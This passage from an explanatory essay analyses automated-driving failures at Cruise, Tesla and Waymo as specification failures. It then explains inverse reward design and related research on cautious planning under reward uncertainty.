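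Getting out of traffic is therefore a reasonable proxy for safety after most collisions, just as average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes in most traffic. The proxy fails when someone is under the car or in front of its wheels, because driving towards the kerb can injure them further.

The taxi pulled over because its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. According to an excerpt from Exponent's analysis quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was*, only the woman's raised leg was visible to the relevant lidar sensors just before impact. This caused an error in her estimated position, which led to the misclassification and triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another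 place to stop.

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her legs caused a mismatch in wheel speeds, which put the system into a degraded state that stopped the taxi. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

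The braking threshold can be adapted to this decision. If moving a car with someone underneath is 1,000 times as bad as staying put unnecessarily, the car should stay put whenever the chance of a person being there exceeds about 0.1%. The taxi's data already included a pedestrian whom another car had hit three seconds before, the moment the taxi lost track of her, and an impact with something in the road.

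Waiting would also have been much safer than in Tempe. Uber's SUV travelled almost 19 metres during its one-second wait, whereas Cruise's taxi had stopped and would have stayed still while it waited. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving again. Koopman argues that it should not have moved without their approval.

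### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems and stated that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary after this collision. The recall report does not explain how the new software determines when to keep a car stationary, what evidence it uses, or how often it leaves a car stopped in traffic unnecessarily.

Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in less than three years. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles before the crash. The chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. The crash therefore fits the higher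 rate better, although a single event is weak evidence.

The recall dealt only with what the taxi did after the collision. It did not change how Cruise's cars accelerated towards people in a crosswalk, or fix their failure to account for collisions between other road users. After two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, separately investigated how the cars behaved around pedestrians.

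California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not clearly told officials about the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its employees. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), supervised driving resumed on 14 May 2024. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

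### Learned parts and written rules

According to the NTSB, Uber's engineers chose the one-second wait, the limits on braking and jerk, the treatment of "other" objects as static, and the decision to drop an object's history when its classification changed. These look like hand-written rules. The technical description does not state which parts of the system were trained from data, and it gives no loss function for the classifier or any other part. The unstable classifications could have come from a poor loss function, too few examples of people pushing bicycles, the way the system combined its sensor data, or something else.

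In the Cruise taxi, at least the prediction of the woman's path came from machine learning, according to Koopman, who cites the Exponent analysis. The prediction was correct for the taxi's own lane, which she left before the taxi reached the crosswalk, but it didn't cover the possibility that something would send her back. Koopman notes that she might have run back herself if she had seen the Nissan coming. Training a network to minimize average path error would do little to prepare it for such a rare reversal, but the public version of the analysis does not disclose what loss Cruise used.

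The choice between pulling over and staying put appears to have followed written rules, since Exponent describes particular collision types leading to particular manoeuvres. Many of the technical pages in Exponent's report are redacted, and the public text does not establish whether any of the collision-detection software was learned. The intended objective for both vehicles included not injuring pedestrians, but the public records do not show how either company expressed that objective in training.

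### Perception, management or specification

These crashes can be read as failures of perception, and better perception alone might have prevented the worst outcome in both cases. Uber's system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. If it had done so steadily, it could have used her speed to predict that she would cross. Cruise's system lost track of where its taxi had hit someone. If it had recognised a frontal collision with a pedestrian, its existing rules should have kept the taxi still.

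Better rules could also have helped without any improvement in perception. A record of the Tempe pedestrian's positions would have shown something moving across the road, however the system classified it. A rule against moving after an impact near a pedestrian the system had recently lost track of would have kept the taxi stopped, even though the system misdiagnosed the impact. Uber's simulation cannot separate the effect of better perception from that of better rules, because the later software both classified the woman correctly and used the revised rules.

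The management explanation is strongest for Tempe, where the company relied on a human operator to make up for the system's known limits but barely supervised her. It may also help explain why the faulty rules survived, since the head of operations was also the safety manager and nobody worked solely on assessing such risks. For San Francisco, the leadership failures that Quinn Emanuel identified concern what Cruise told regulators and the public after the crash, so they cannot explain why the taxi moved. The law firm did not review the safety of Cruise's engineering.

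In the San Francisco crash, designers would not have needed to foresee the Nissan to ask what a car should do when it has hit something and does not know where that thing is. A critic could still object that almost any crash looks like a specification failure afterwards, because someone can always write the missing rule. The objection has some force here. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the taxi could have tracked a pedestrian through this sequence of events.

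The objection is weaker for the Tempe crash. Uber's operators regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it. Uber had anticipated the situation, yet its software had no explicit goal for such pedestrians. Because of this omission, according to the NTSB, the software failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian and wrongly predicted her path, so the perception failure was partly a specification failure.

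Uber's designers also knew that perception would make mistakes, which is why they added the one-second wait. They wrote a rule for false alarms but relied on the operator to handle real hazards that the system misjudged. The system treated an unidentified object as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. Cruise's software was more cautious before the collision, braking for an unidentified object in case it was a person. Its post-collision rules had no similar precaution for uncertainty about where that person was.

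The evidence supports calling both crashes specification failures in a broad sense, because the rules for acting under uncertainty did not match what the designers wanted. Perception also failed in both crashes, as did management in Tempe. The public record does not show that training had rewarded the dangerous behaviour, so the evidence does not support calling either crash reward hacking.

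## Rolling stops and stopped school buses

From October 2020 until early 2022, some Teslas drove through stop signs because Tesla had designed them to, whereas nobody at Uber or Cruise had wanted what their cars did in Tempe and San Francisco. Tesla described the feature in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

### Seven conditions at a stop sign

The "rolling stop" was a feature in the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. It let the car go through an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping completely. The right setting had to be switched on, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph, have a clear enough view, and detect no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars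 near the intersection. If any of these conditions wasn't met, the car came to a complete stop.

After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the feature through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

The software did what its designers had chosen, but their choice conflicted with the law. Tesla's filing does not disclose a training objective for any part of FSD or indicate a fault in training. Whether this counts as misspecification depends on whose wishes matter. The feature did what Tesla wanted, but the intended objective also includes the wishes of other people the car affects, and a cyclist approaching an all-way stop presumably wants the cars there to stop.

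A full stop could protect someone even at an intersection that appeared empty, because the car had to rely on its own sensors to detect other road users. If it missed a cyclist, it could roll through, whereas a full stop would have given both of them more time.

The benefit is also tiny. If a full stop takes two seconds longer and the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a rolling stop saves time worth about one cent. At the US government's figure of $11.6 million for a statistical life, a one-in-a-billion chance of a death per stop cancels that saving. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was lower, Tesla would need about three billion rolling stops without a death. The filing does not give the number of rolling stops, so the absence of known crashes is weak evidence that they were safe. A law that always requires a full stop removes the need to estimate such a small risk.

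### Getting out of a school bus's way

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign on a hinged arm when they stop in the road to let children on and off. Texas law, for example, requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

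Making way for a bus is usually sensible, just as pulling over after a collision usually was for Cruise's taxis. According to Waymo, the features were present before August without causing this behaviour. They became a problem only when engineers changed another part of the software. Similarly, a reward tuned with one learning algorithm can fail with another.

Waymo says its remedy stops the software from prioritizing not blocking other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. It does not disclose whether that priority came from a written rule, a cost-function weight or training. It also does not disclose the training objective, so the case cannot be classed as reward hacking.

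### First reports and the recall

NHTSA's investigation began with a media report from Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

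Waymo says its engineers found the fault that month while studying a rise in such events. It installed the update on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule.

The Austin school district had been documenting violations with cameras on its buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cites a letter in which the district listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as saying that five of the incidents came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the company's software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the updates.

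Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and refused to suspend service at school times. The formal filing followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall required no further repair.

The violations continued after Waymo finished the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions one on 1 December, two weeks later. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, puts Austin's count at 23 by late January 2026 and also gives a figure for Atlanta.

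| Counted by | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin district | Violations | School year to late November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin district | Violations | School year to late January 2026 | 23 |
| Atlanta schools | Violations | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 |

Waymo's count is lower partly because not every violation leads to a citation. The Atlanta count starts three months before the faulty August release, so the release cannot explain any violations from those months.

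Austin recorded about six violations a month before late November and about two a month over the next two months. The winter holidays account for some of the drop, but the figures fit Waymo's statement that the update had improved its cars' behaviour. They also show that violations continued after the update.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

One later violation had a different immediate trigger. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while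 its stop arms were still out.

A change in the software's priorities would probably not have prevented this violation, because the car had received the wrong answer about the bus from a person. Referring the question to a person was a sensible precaution, but it made the decision depend on that person's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman judged that the recall had not fully addressed the issue. That judgement rests on the continuing violations and requires no knowledge of how Waymo trained its software. The NTSB added another Austin violation, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

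In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo said its cars had received no citations since March. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing of 6 November, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is not public.

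That majority does not show that the update made the problem worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, and roughly eight months of school followed before the query. If NHTSA's count covers all of that time, most incidents could have happened after the update even if the monthly rate had dropped by 70%. NHTSA is using the query to determine what caused the later incidents and has not yet reached a finding.

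### Better than human drivers?

Waymo defends its record by saying its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's chief safety officer says the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and are safer around them than human drivers. He adds that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year.

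The pedestrian statistic covers injuries on all roads, so it does not show how often the cars pass stopped buses. The Austin figures are more relevant, but comparing them requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers encounter stopped buses. Waymo's 23 violations in about half a school year amount to roughly 46 a year. If human drivers commit 10,000 a year, Waymo's cars have a lower violation rate only if they account for more than about 0.5% of all encounters with stopped buses in the city. The share would have to be higher now, because the district has reduced the number of human violations.

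In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would help settle the comparison. It also asked for a brief explanation of the decision-making behind each violation. None of the letter's 12 requests is about a loss, a reward or a training objective.

Waymo also points out that none of these violations caused a collision, but 23 passes are too few to show that passing is safe. Even if each pass carried a 12% risk of a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 23 passes. The real risk is probably far lower, partly because the cars' sensors keep working while the cars pass a bus.

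However, good sensors cannot reveal a child who is completely hidden. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a girl who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car did better than most drivers would have but still could not avoid her. A child stepping out from in front of a bus can be just as hard to see, which is a good reason to require cars to wait.

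### Few collisions to learn from

A car could, in principle, learn to wait for a school bus from a reward that covers only collisions and delay, provided that death and delay were valued correctly. Suppose that one pass in 10,000 kills a child. At $11.6 million per death, the expected cost of each pass is $1,160, far more than the cost of a minute's delay, so the best policy would be to wait.

A system that learns by trial and error would first have to experience the collisions. If each pass has a probability $q$ of causing one, the chance of at least one collision in $n$ passes is

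$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each pass of a stopped school bus has probability $q = 1/10{,}000$ of causing a collision, the chance of at least one collision is about 10% after 1,000 passes and reaches 95% only after about 30,000. Until the first collision, the reward for passing is always higher than the reward for waiting. Engineers can make children run out more often in a simulator, but they have to choose how often, and that choice determines what the system learns about the risk.

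Stopped school buses are also a small part of driving. If Waymo's cars met 5,000 of them a week while driving two million miles, they would meet one every 400 miles. Mistakes around them would hardly change the average loss over all driving. Unusual encounters, such as approaching a bus from a side street, are even rarer.

Human drivers often break this rule, which is a problem for networks trained to imitate them. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the bus. Four passed while the Waymo car was stopped, and the fifth followed the Waymo car past. A network trained to match those five drivers' paths would have a lower loss if it passed the bus too. Waymo did not say in its recall filing whether its cars learned from recordings of human drivers, so this weakness of imitation cannot be assumed to explain the violations.

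### Putting the law in the reward

Because collisions are rare, designers can add a separate penalty for breaking the law to the reward. In the example above, they could deduct the equivalent of $1,160 every time the car passes a stopped school bus. The average penalty per pass would be the same as for one death in 10,000 passes, but the system would receive it on its first violation.

This requires the designers to estimate the risk or decide how much the law should count regardless of risk. Legality is hard to score, and other terms in the reward can outweigh a penalty for breaking the law. If the same reward deducted $2,000 for blocking a priority vehicle, a car that wrongly predicted it was blocking the bus would score better by breaking the law. Waymo's explanation describes this kind of conflict, but its filing does not show that a reward caused it.

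The term also depends on an accurate description of the situation. If the software or a remote assistant wrongly reports that the bus has no active signals, the car has no basis for predicting a penalty for passing it. A simulator can supply the correct description during training, but on the road the car has only its sensors and any advice it receives.

Traffic law has exceptions too, such as when a police officer waves cars through a red light. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A fixed penalty for crossing on red would have been wrong while the officer was waving the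 car on, and an exception for police directions would still have to specify what the car should do when the officer is hidden from view.

### Teslas at red lights

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's FSD over violations that, unlike the rolling stop, Tesla has not described as features. The agency opened its preliminary evaluation on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. NHTSA estimates that 2.9 million vehicles have the system.

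In six crash reports, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle. At least some of these cars seem to have stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted on the problem there. Other reports allege that cars using FSD entered oncoming lanes, tried to turn the wrong way onto a road despite the signs, or went straight from a turn-only lane.

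Many of these reports are complaints that NHTSA has not verified, and the totals do not give the rate of violations. The high share of crashes is also misleading, because companies must report certain crashes to the agency, but a driver who notices a harmless violation may never complain.

A driver must supervise FSD at all times and is responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers get enough warning to intervene, as well as how the system responds to signals and road markings. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA said it had received 62 complaints by 3 December and asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD and a timeline of each crash. CBT News reports that Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because it still had 8,313 records to review.

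NHTSA's investigation of the traffic violations still appears to be a preliminary evaluation. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that NHTSA upgraded an FSD investigation in March 2026, but that investigation concerns poor visibility. The public documents on the traffic violations do not disclose what objective Tesla trained FSD on, so they cannot show whether a loss function contributed to the violations.

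### Water on a 40 mph road

Some hazards, such as floodwater, have no traffic signal. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but it slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because they could do the same on other fast roads.

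The car detected the hazard but only slowed down, so better detection alone would not have fixed the fault. Slowing down is reasonable in shallow water, but a car can lose control in deep water even at reduced speed. Waymo's designers may have considered floods in general, since the software could recognise dangerous water, but its approved operating conditions did not exclude this flood. The filing does not disclose whether the decision to keep driving came from a written rule or from training.

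On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving where and when fast roads were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. In November 2026, it similarly halted all driving on US freeways after California barred its cars from the state's freeways because they had entered active construction zones.

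## Reading the designed reward as evidence of what was meant

A reward that engineers tuned on dry roads still scores every way of driving through a flood, and a car that simply maximizes the reward will act on those scores. The conference abstract of *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a similar example, in which designers thinking of clean roads write a reward that makes a car drive too fast on snow. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and rely on it only for the kinds of situation the designer had in mind.

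What a robot can learn from a reward about what the designer meant depends on which other rewards the designer could have written, and on whether those would have led to different behaviour in training. People interpret speech in much the same way. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

The CARLA reward has a tiny collision penalty. On a route that a car can complete safely, doing so is the best policy whatever the size of the penalty. If the designers had only such routes in mind, the small penalty is hardly any evidence that they thought crashes mattered little.

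### From the written reward to the intended one

The method begins with a model of the designer. A list of features $\phi(\xi)$ describes a trip $\xi$, for example by its number of steps and the number of grass cells it crosses. A reward is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the trip scores $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, which is every feature times its weight, added up. The designer wants the weights $w^*$ but writes down $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$. A robot that follows the written weights in that environment makes trips with average features $\tilde\phi$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the probability of the designer writing $\tilde w$ is

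$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

The term $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ measures how well the robot would do in training by the designer's true standards. The higher it is, the more likely the designer is to write the reward that produces it. $\beta$ represents the designer's skill. When $\beta$ is zero, the designer writes rewards at random, and when it is high, the designer almost always writes one that works well in training.

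The robot knows $\tilde w$ and has to infer $w^*$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the intended weights are $w$:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi'\right) d\tilde w'$$

The prior $P(w)$ is the probability the robot assigned to $w$ before it received the written reward. The integral runs over every reward $\tilde w'$ the designer could have written, and $\tilde\phi'$ stands for the average features each would produce. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ stops the inference from favouring weights that give all behaviour a high score.

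In an invented example, a robot loses 1 point for each step, and the training map has two routes to the goal. One takes four steps and crosses a grass cell, and the other takes six steps on dirt. The robot takes the dirt route under the reward the designer wrote, but the designer could have written a reward that sends it over the grass. The intended weight on grass is either −5 or 0, and the robot initially considers these equally likely.

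If the weight is −5, the dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −9. With $\beta = 1$, the designer would write the dirt-route reward 95% of the time. If the weight is 0, the grass route scores −4, and the designer would write the dirt-route reward 12% of the time. The probability that the designer dislikes grass therefore rises from 50% to 89%. With $\beta = 3$, it would rise to 99.8%.

### Three planners and a lava cell

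Now suppose the robot meets lava, which was nowhere on the training map. The intended weight on lava could be −10, 0 or +1, and the robot's prior gives each a probability of one third. No reward could have made the robot cross lava in training, so the designer's choice of reward is no evidence about lava, and all three weights remain equally likely.

The robot can reach its goal in four steps by crossing one lava cell, or in eight steps by going around it. It still loses 1 point for each step.

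| Intended weight on lava | Crossing | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +1 | −3 | −8 |
| Average | −7 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

The designer did not think of lava, so the written reward gives it a weight of 0. A robot that takes this literally crosses. A robot that maximises the average score also crosses, because −7 is better than −8. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning for the average is the same as planning with the average weights, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect of its own. They recommend a cautious planner instead, and the one they use chooses the trip with the best worst case. It takes the detour. (Its worst case is the worst of several possible rewards, unlike in measures of tail risk, which look at the worst outcomes under one reward.)

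The prior matters most in these new situations because the designer's reward provides no evidence about them. If the worst candidate weight on lava were −3 instead of −10, crossing would score −7 at worst, and even the cautious planner would cross. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how to choose the prior, but did not expect a universal answer. Someone still has to decide how bad an unknown thing might be, just as someone has to guess the size of a collision penalty.

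### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

The experiment had four conditions, which differed in what the robot could sense:

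- **Side effects.** The robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but the lava indicator never came on in training.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agreed about every cell in training. At test time, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, with no indicator for lava. The designer's reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target.
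- **Classifier features.** The robot received the same kind of numbers, but a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used the label.

A robot using inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered lava less often than one that optimized the written reward literally. The paper shows the rates only in a bar chart. Two reviewers of the submitted version asked for a label or units on the chart's vertical axis, and one also asked what the error bars meant. The chart therefore supports a claim about which method did better, but not a precise estimate of the difference.

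The results with raw observations were close to those with a lava indicator, and they are more impressive because a real robot will rarely have a sensor for a hazard that nobody thought of. Lava produced unfamiliar combinations of the 50 numbers, and the robot had not learned how to weigh them in training. Some of the remaining candidate rewards therefore penalised lava heavily, so the cautious planner avoided it.

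All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It had no category for lava, so it had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. If it picked among the three at random, a map with five lava cells would have an 87% chance of containing at least one false target. The classifier also made the inference harder. The candidate rewards were linear in the raw numbers, but the robot's behaviour in training depended on the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers.

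### Unknown gold and a movable zero

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. If the unknown cell might be worth −10, 0 or +100 points, its average value is 30, but the robot still walks round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids a giant pot of gold.

The cautious planner's choice also depends on which outcome the designer scores as zero. Adding a constant to every trip's score doesn't change an ordinary planner's choice, but it can change a worst-case planner's choice if the constant differs between candidate rewards. Suppose the robot in the lava example scores each trip relative to crossing. Crossing then scores 0 under every candidate, and the detour scores +6, −4 or −5. The two routes still rank in the same order under each candidate, but the detour's worst case is now −5, so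 the cautious planner walks across the lava.

The designer has to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three: the robot's initial state, the average features of its training trips, and a measure of the total reward available. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

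The method also needs a candidate reward close to the intended one. The paper considers only linear rewards and warns that they might fail if the robot identified terrain by its red, green and blue values. In Lavaland's illustrations, lava is red, the target yellow and grass green. Pure yellow is red plus green, so a linear reward that gives −10 to lava and +1 to the target must give +11 to grass. No linear reward on these colour values can express what the designer wants, so caution about the remaining candidates may not help.

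The model of the designer is another weak point. It allows for mistakes but treats them as independent, so it misses habits that designers share, like the one that led some of the Hungry Thirsty experts to reward endless drinking. A robot using inverse reward design would treat the drinking it saw in training as evidence that the designer wanted it.

### Staying put in traffic

When the candidate rewards disagree strongly, a robot whose reference point is its initial state tends to stay where it is. In Lavaland, the robot only loses time by doing this. A car on a motorway cannot do the same, because even at a deceleration of 7 m/s² it needs about four seconds and 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and it is then stationary in a lane of fast traffic.

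The choice of reference point can hide this danger. Scoring the initial state as zero under every candidate assumes that we know how bad it is to stay there, but a car's designers may be just as unsure how bad it is to block a lane. Suppose one candidate reward gives −2 for stopping and −5 for driving on slowly, and another, which penalizes rear-end crashes more heavily, gives −100 for stopping and −20 for driving on. On these scores, driving on has the better worst case. If stopping counts as zero under both candidates, driving on scores −3 under the first and +80 under the second. Its worst case is now −3, which is below the zero for stopping, so the car stops.

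Using the training average as the reference point has a different risk, because the robot then tries to match what it would have done in training. If speed is one of the features, a car on a snowy road would tend towards the speed it learned on clear roads.

No single manoeuvre is a safe default for a car. Stopping in the lane can cause a crash, and when Cruise's taxi pulled over after its collision, it dragged a pedestrian along the road. A cautious planner has to compare the dangers of each manoeuvre in its current situation, which requires a reward that represents those dangers reasonably well.

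### Showing the designer new traffic scenes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually need to ask the designer questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a system that does so while the reward is still in development. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rewards and searches for a traffic scene in which the designer's answer would narrow them down most. The designer watches how the car drives in that scene under the current reward, then revises the reward.

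This search tends to find failures, although the algorithm does not look for them directly. The designer's answer for a scene can rule out candidate rewards only if the candidates lead to different driving there, and in such scenes the current reward has a good chance of being wrong.

The test task was to merge into the leftmost lane of a simulated three-lane highway with two traffic cones and two other cars, which drove at constant speed. The reward had six weights. The team generated 274,000 layouts for development and 91,000 for testing, and compared the scenes the algorithm selected with random scenes and with the scenes where cars and cones were closest.

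With simulated designers, whose true reward the team knew, the algorithm's scenes led to better rewards than either alternative. Some of these scenes looked easy, including one in which the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. He and Dragan suggest that the crowded scenes exposed fewer failures because earlier versions of the reward had already dealt with crowding.

The team then asked 14 robotics experts from its own institution to design rewards over four rounds. It counted violations of seven rules against faults such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road, and the algorithm's scenes again led to the fewest on average. In some of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of these rules. In several of those, it narrowly missed another vehicle.

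The violation count adds up the rules broken at every time step, and the paper lists stopping as a violation. A car that stands still for all ten steps of a trip therefore gets ten violations, while one that hits another car in a single step may get only one. The count can rate a crash as better than standing still, as most of the rewards in the driving audit do. He and Dragan used the count only to evaluate the finished rewards, so this flaw did not affect how the car learned, but it makes "fewest violations" weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

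Each question also takes a lot of computation. The algorithm considers 500 candidate rewards in 64 scenes, so it plans 32,000 trips. This took about four minutes because the simple simulator planned 158 trips per second in large batches. Planning them one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours. If each trip instead required a day of reinforcement learning in CARLA, a single question would take about 88 years on one machine. He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

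The algorithm can only propose scenes that its generator can build. This generator could rearrange cars and cones but not produce a flooded road or a fallen power cable. A designer who thinks of a new feature can add it, and the algorithm then reinterprets all the earlier answers. He and Dragan acknowledge that the car can still fail in ways nobody anticipated if the real road differs drastically from the generated scenes.

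### Asking after deployment

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) proposes asking the questions about environments the robot meets in use. The robot collects these environments into batches and selects a few candidate rewards for each batch. A person then chooses the reward that works best in each environment. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously.

Liampas tested this on 12-by-12 grids with simulated answers. An earlier method, which asks about only one training environment, came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never identified the intended reward exactly. The batch method identified it exactly after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. The simulated answers are the least realistic part of the experiment, because they came from a program that knew the true reward. A real designer would have to judge unfamiliar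 rewards without knowing the true one.

In another experiment, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in every earlier environment, like lava appearing for the first time. The method reached its best performance after about 40 answers. Each of the six batches provided ten answers, so this happened after the fourth batch, before the last features had appeared and before any answer could directly reveal their weights.

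One possible explanation is that the robot was choosing from a fixed list of complete rewards. If only one reward on the list has the right weight for grass, identifying it also gives the weight for lava. Another is that the tests at that stage did not depend on the missing features. In either case, the result is weak evidence that a robot could adapt as quickly to a hazard outside its list.

The cautious planner that worked best in these tests scored each state by its average reward minus the variance, which measures how much the candidates differ. This can be even more pessimistic than planning for the worst case. In the lava example, crossing has an average of −7 and a variance of about 25, so it scores about −32. The planner would choose a certain loss of 30 points over crossing, although crossing loses at most 14 under any candidate. Liampas warns that with a high enough penalty on variance,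 a robot might choose an action that is certain to do harm because every useful action is uncertain.

The more common result was inaction. While the robot was still unsure of the reward, the two cautious planners that Liampas illustrates kept it near the start, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". This behavior faded once the answers had identified the reward, when the robot no longer needed to be cautious.

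### Discounting rewards that are in doubt

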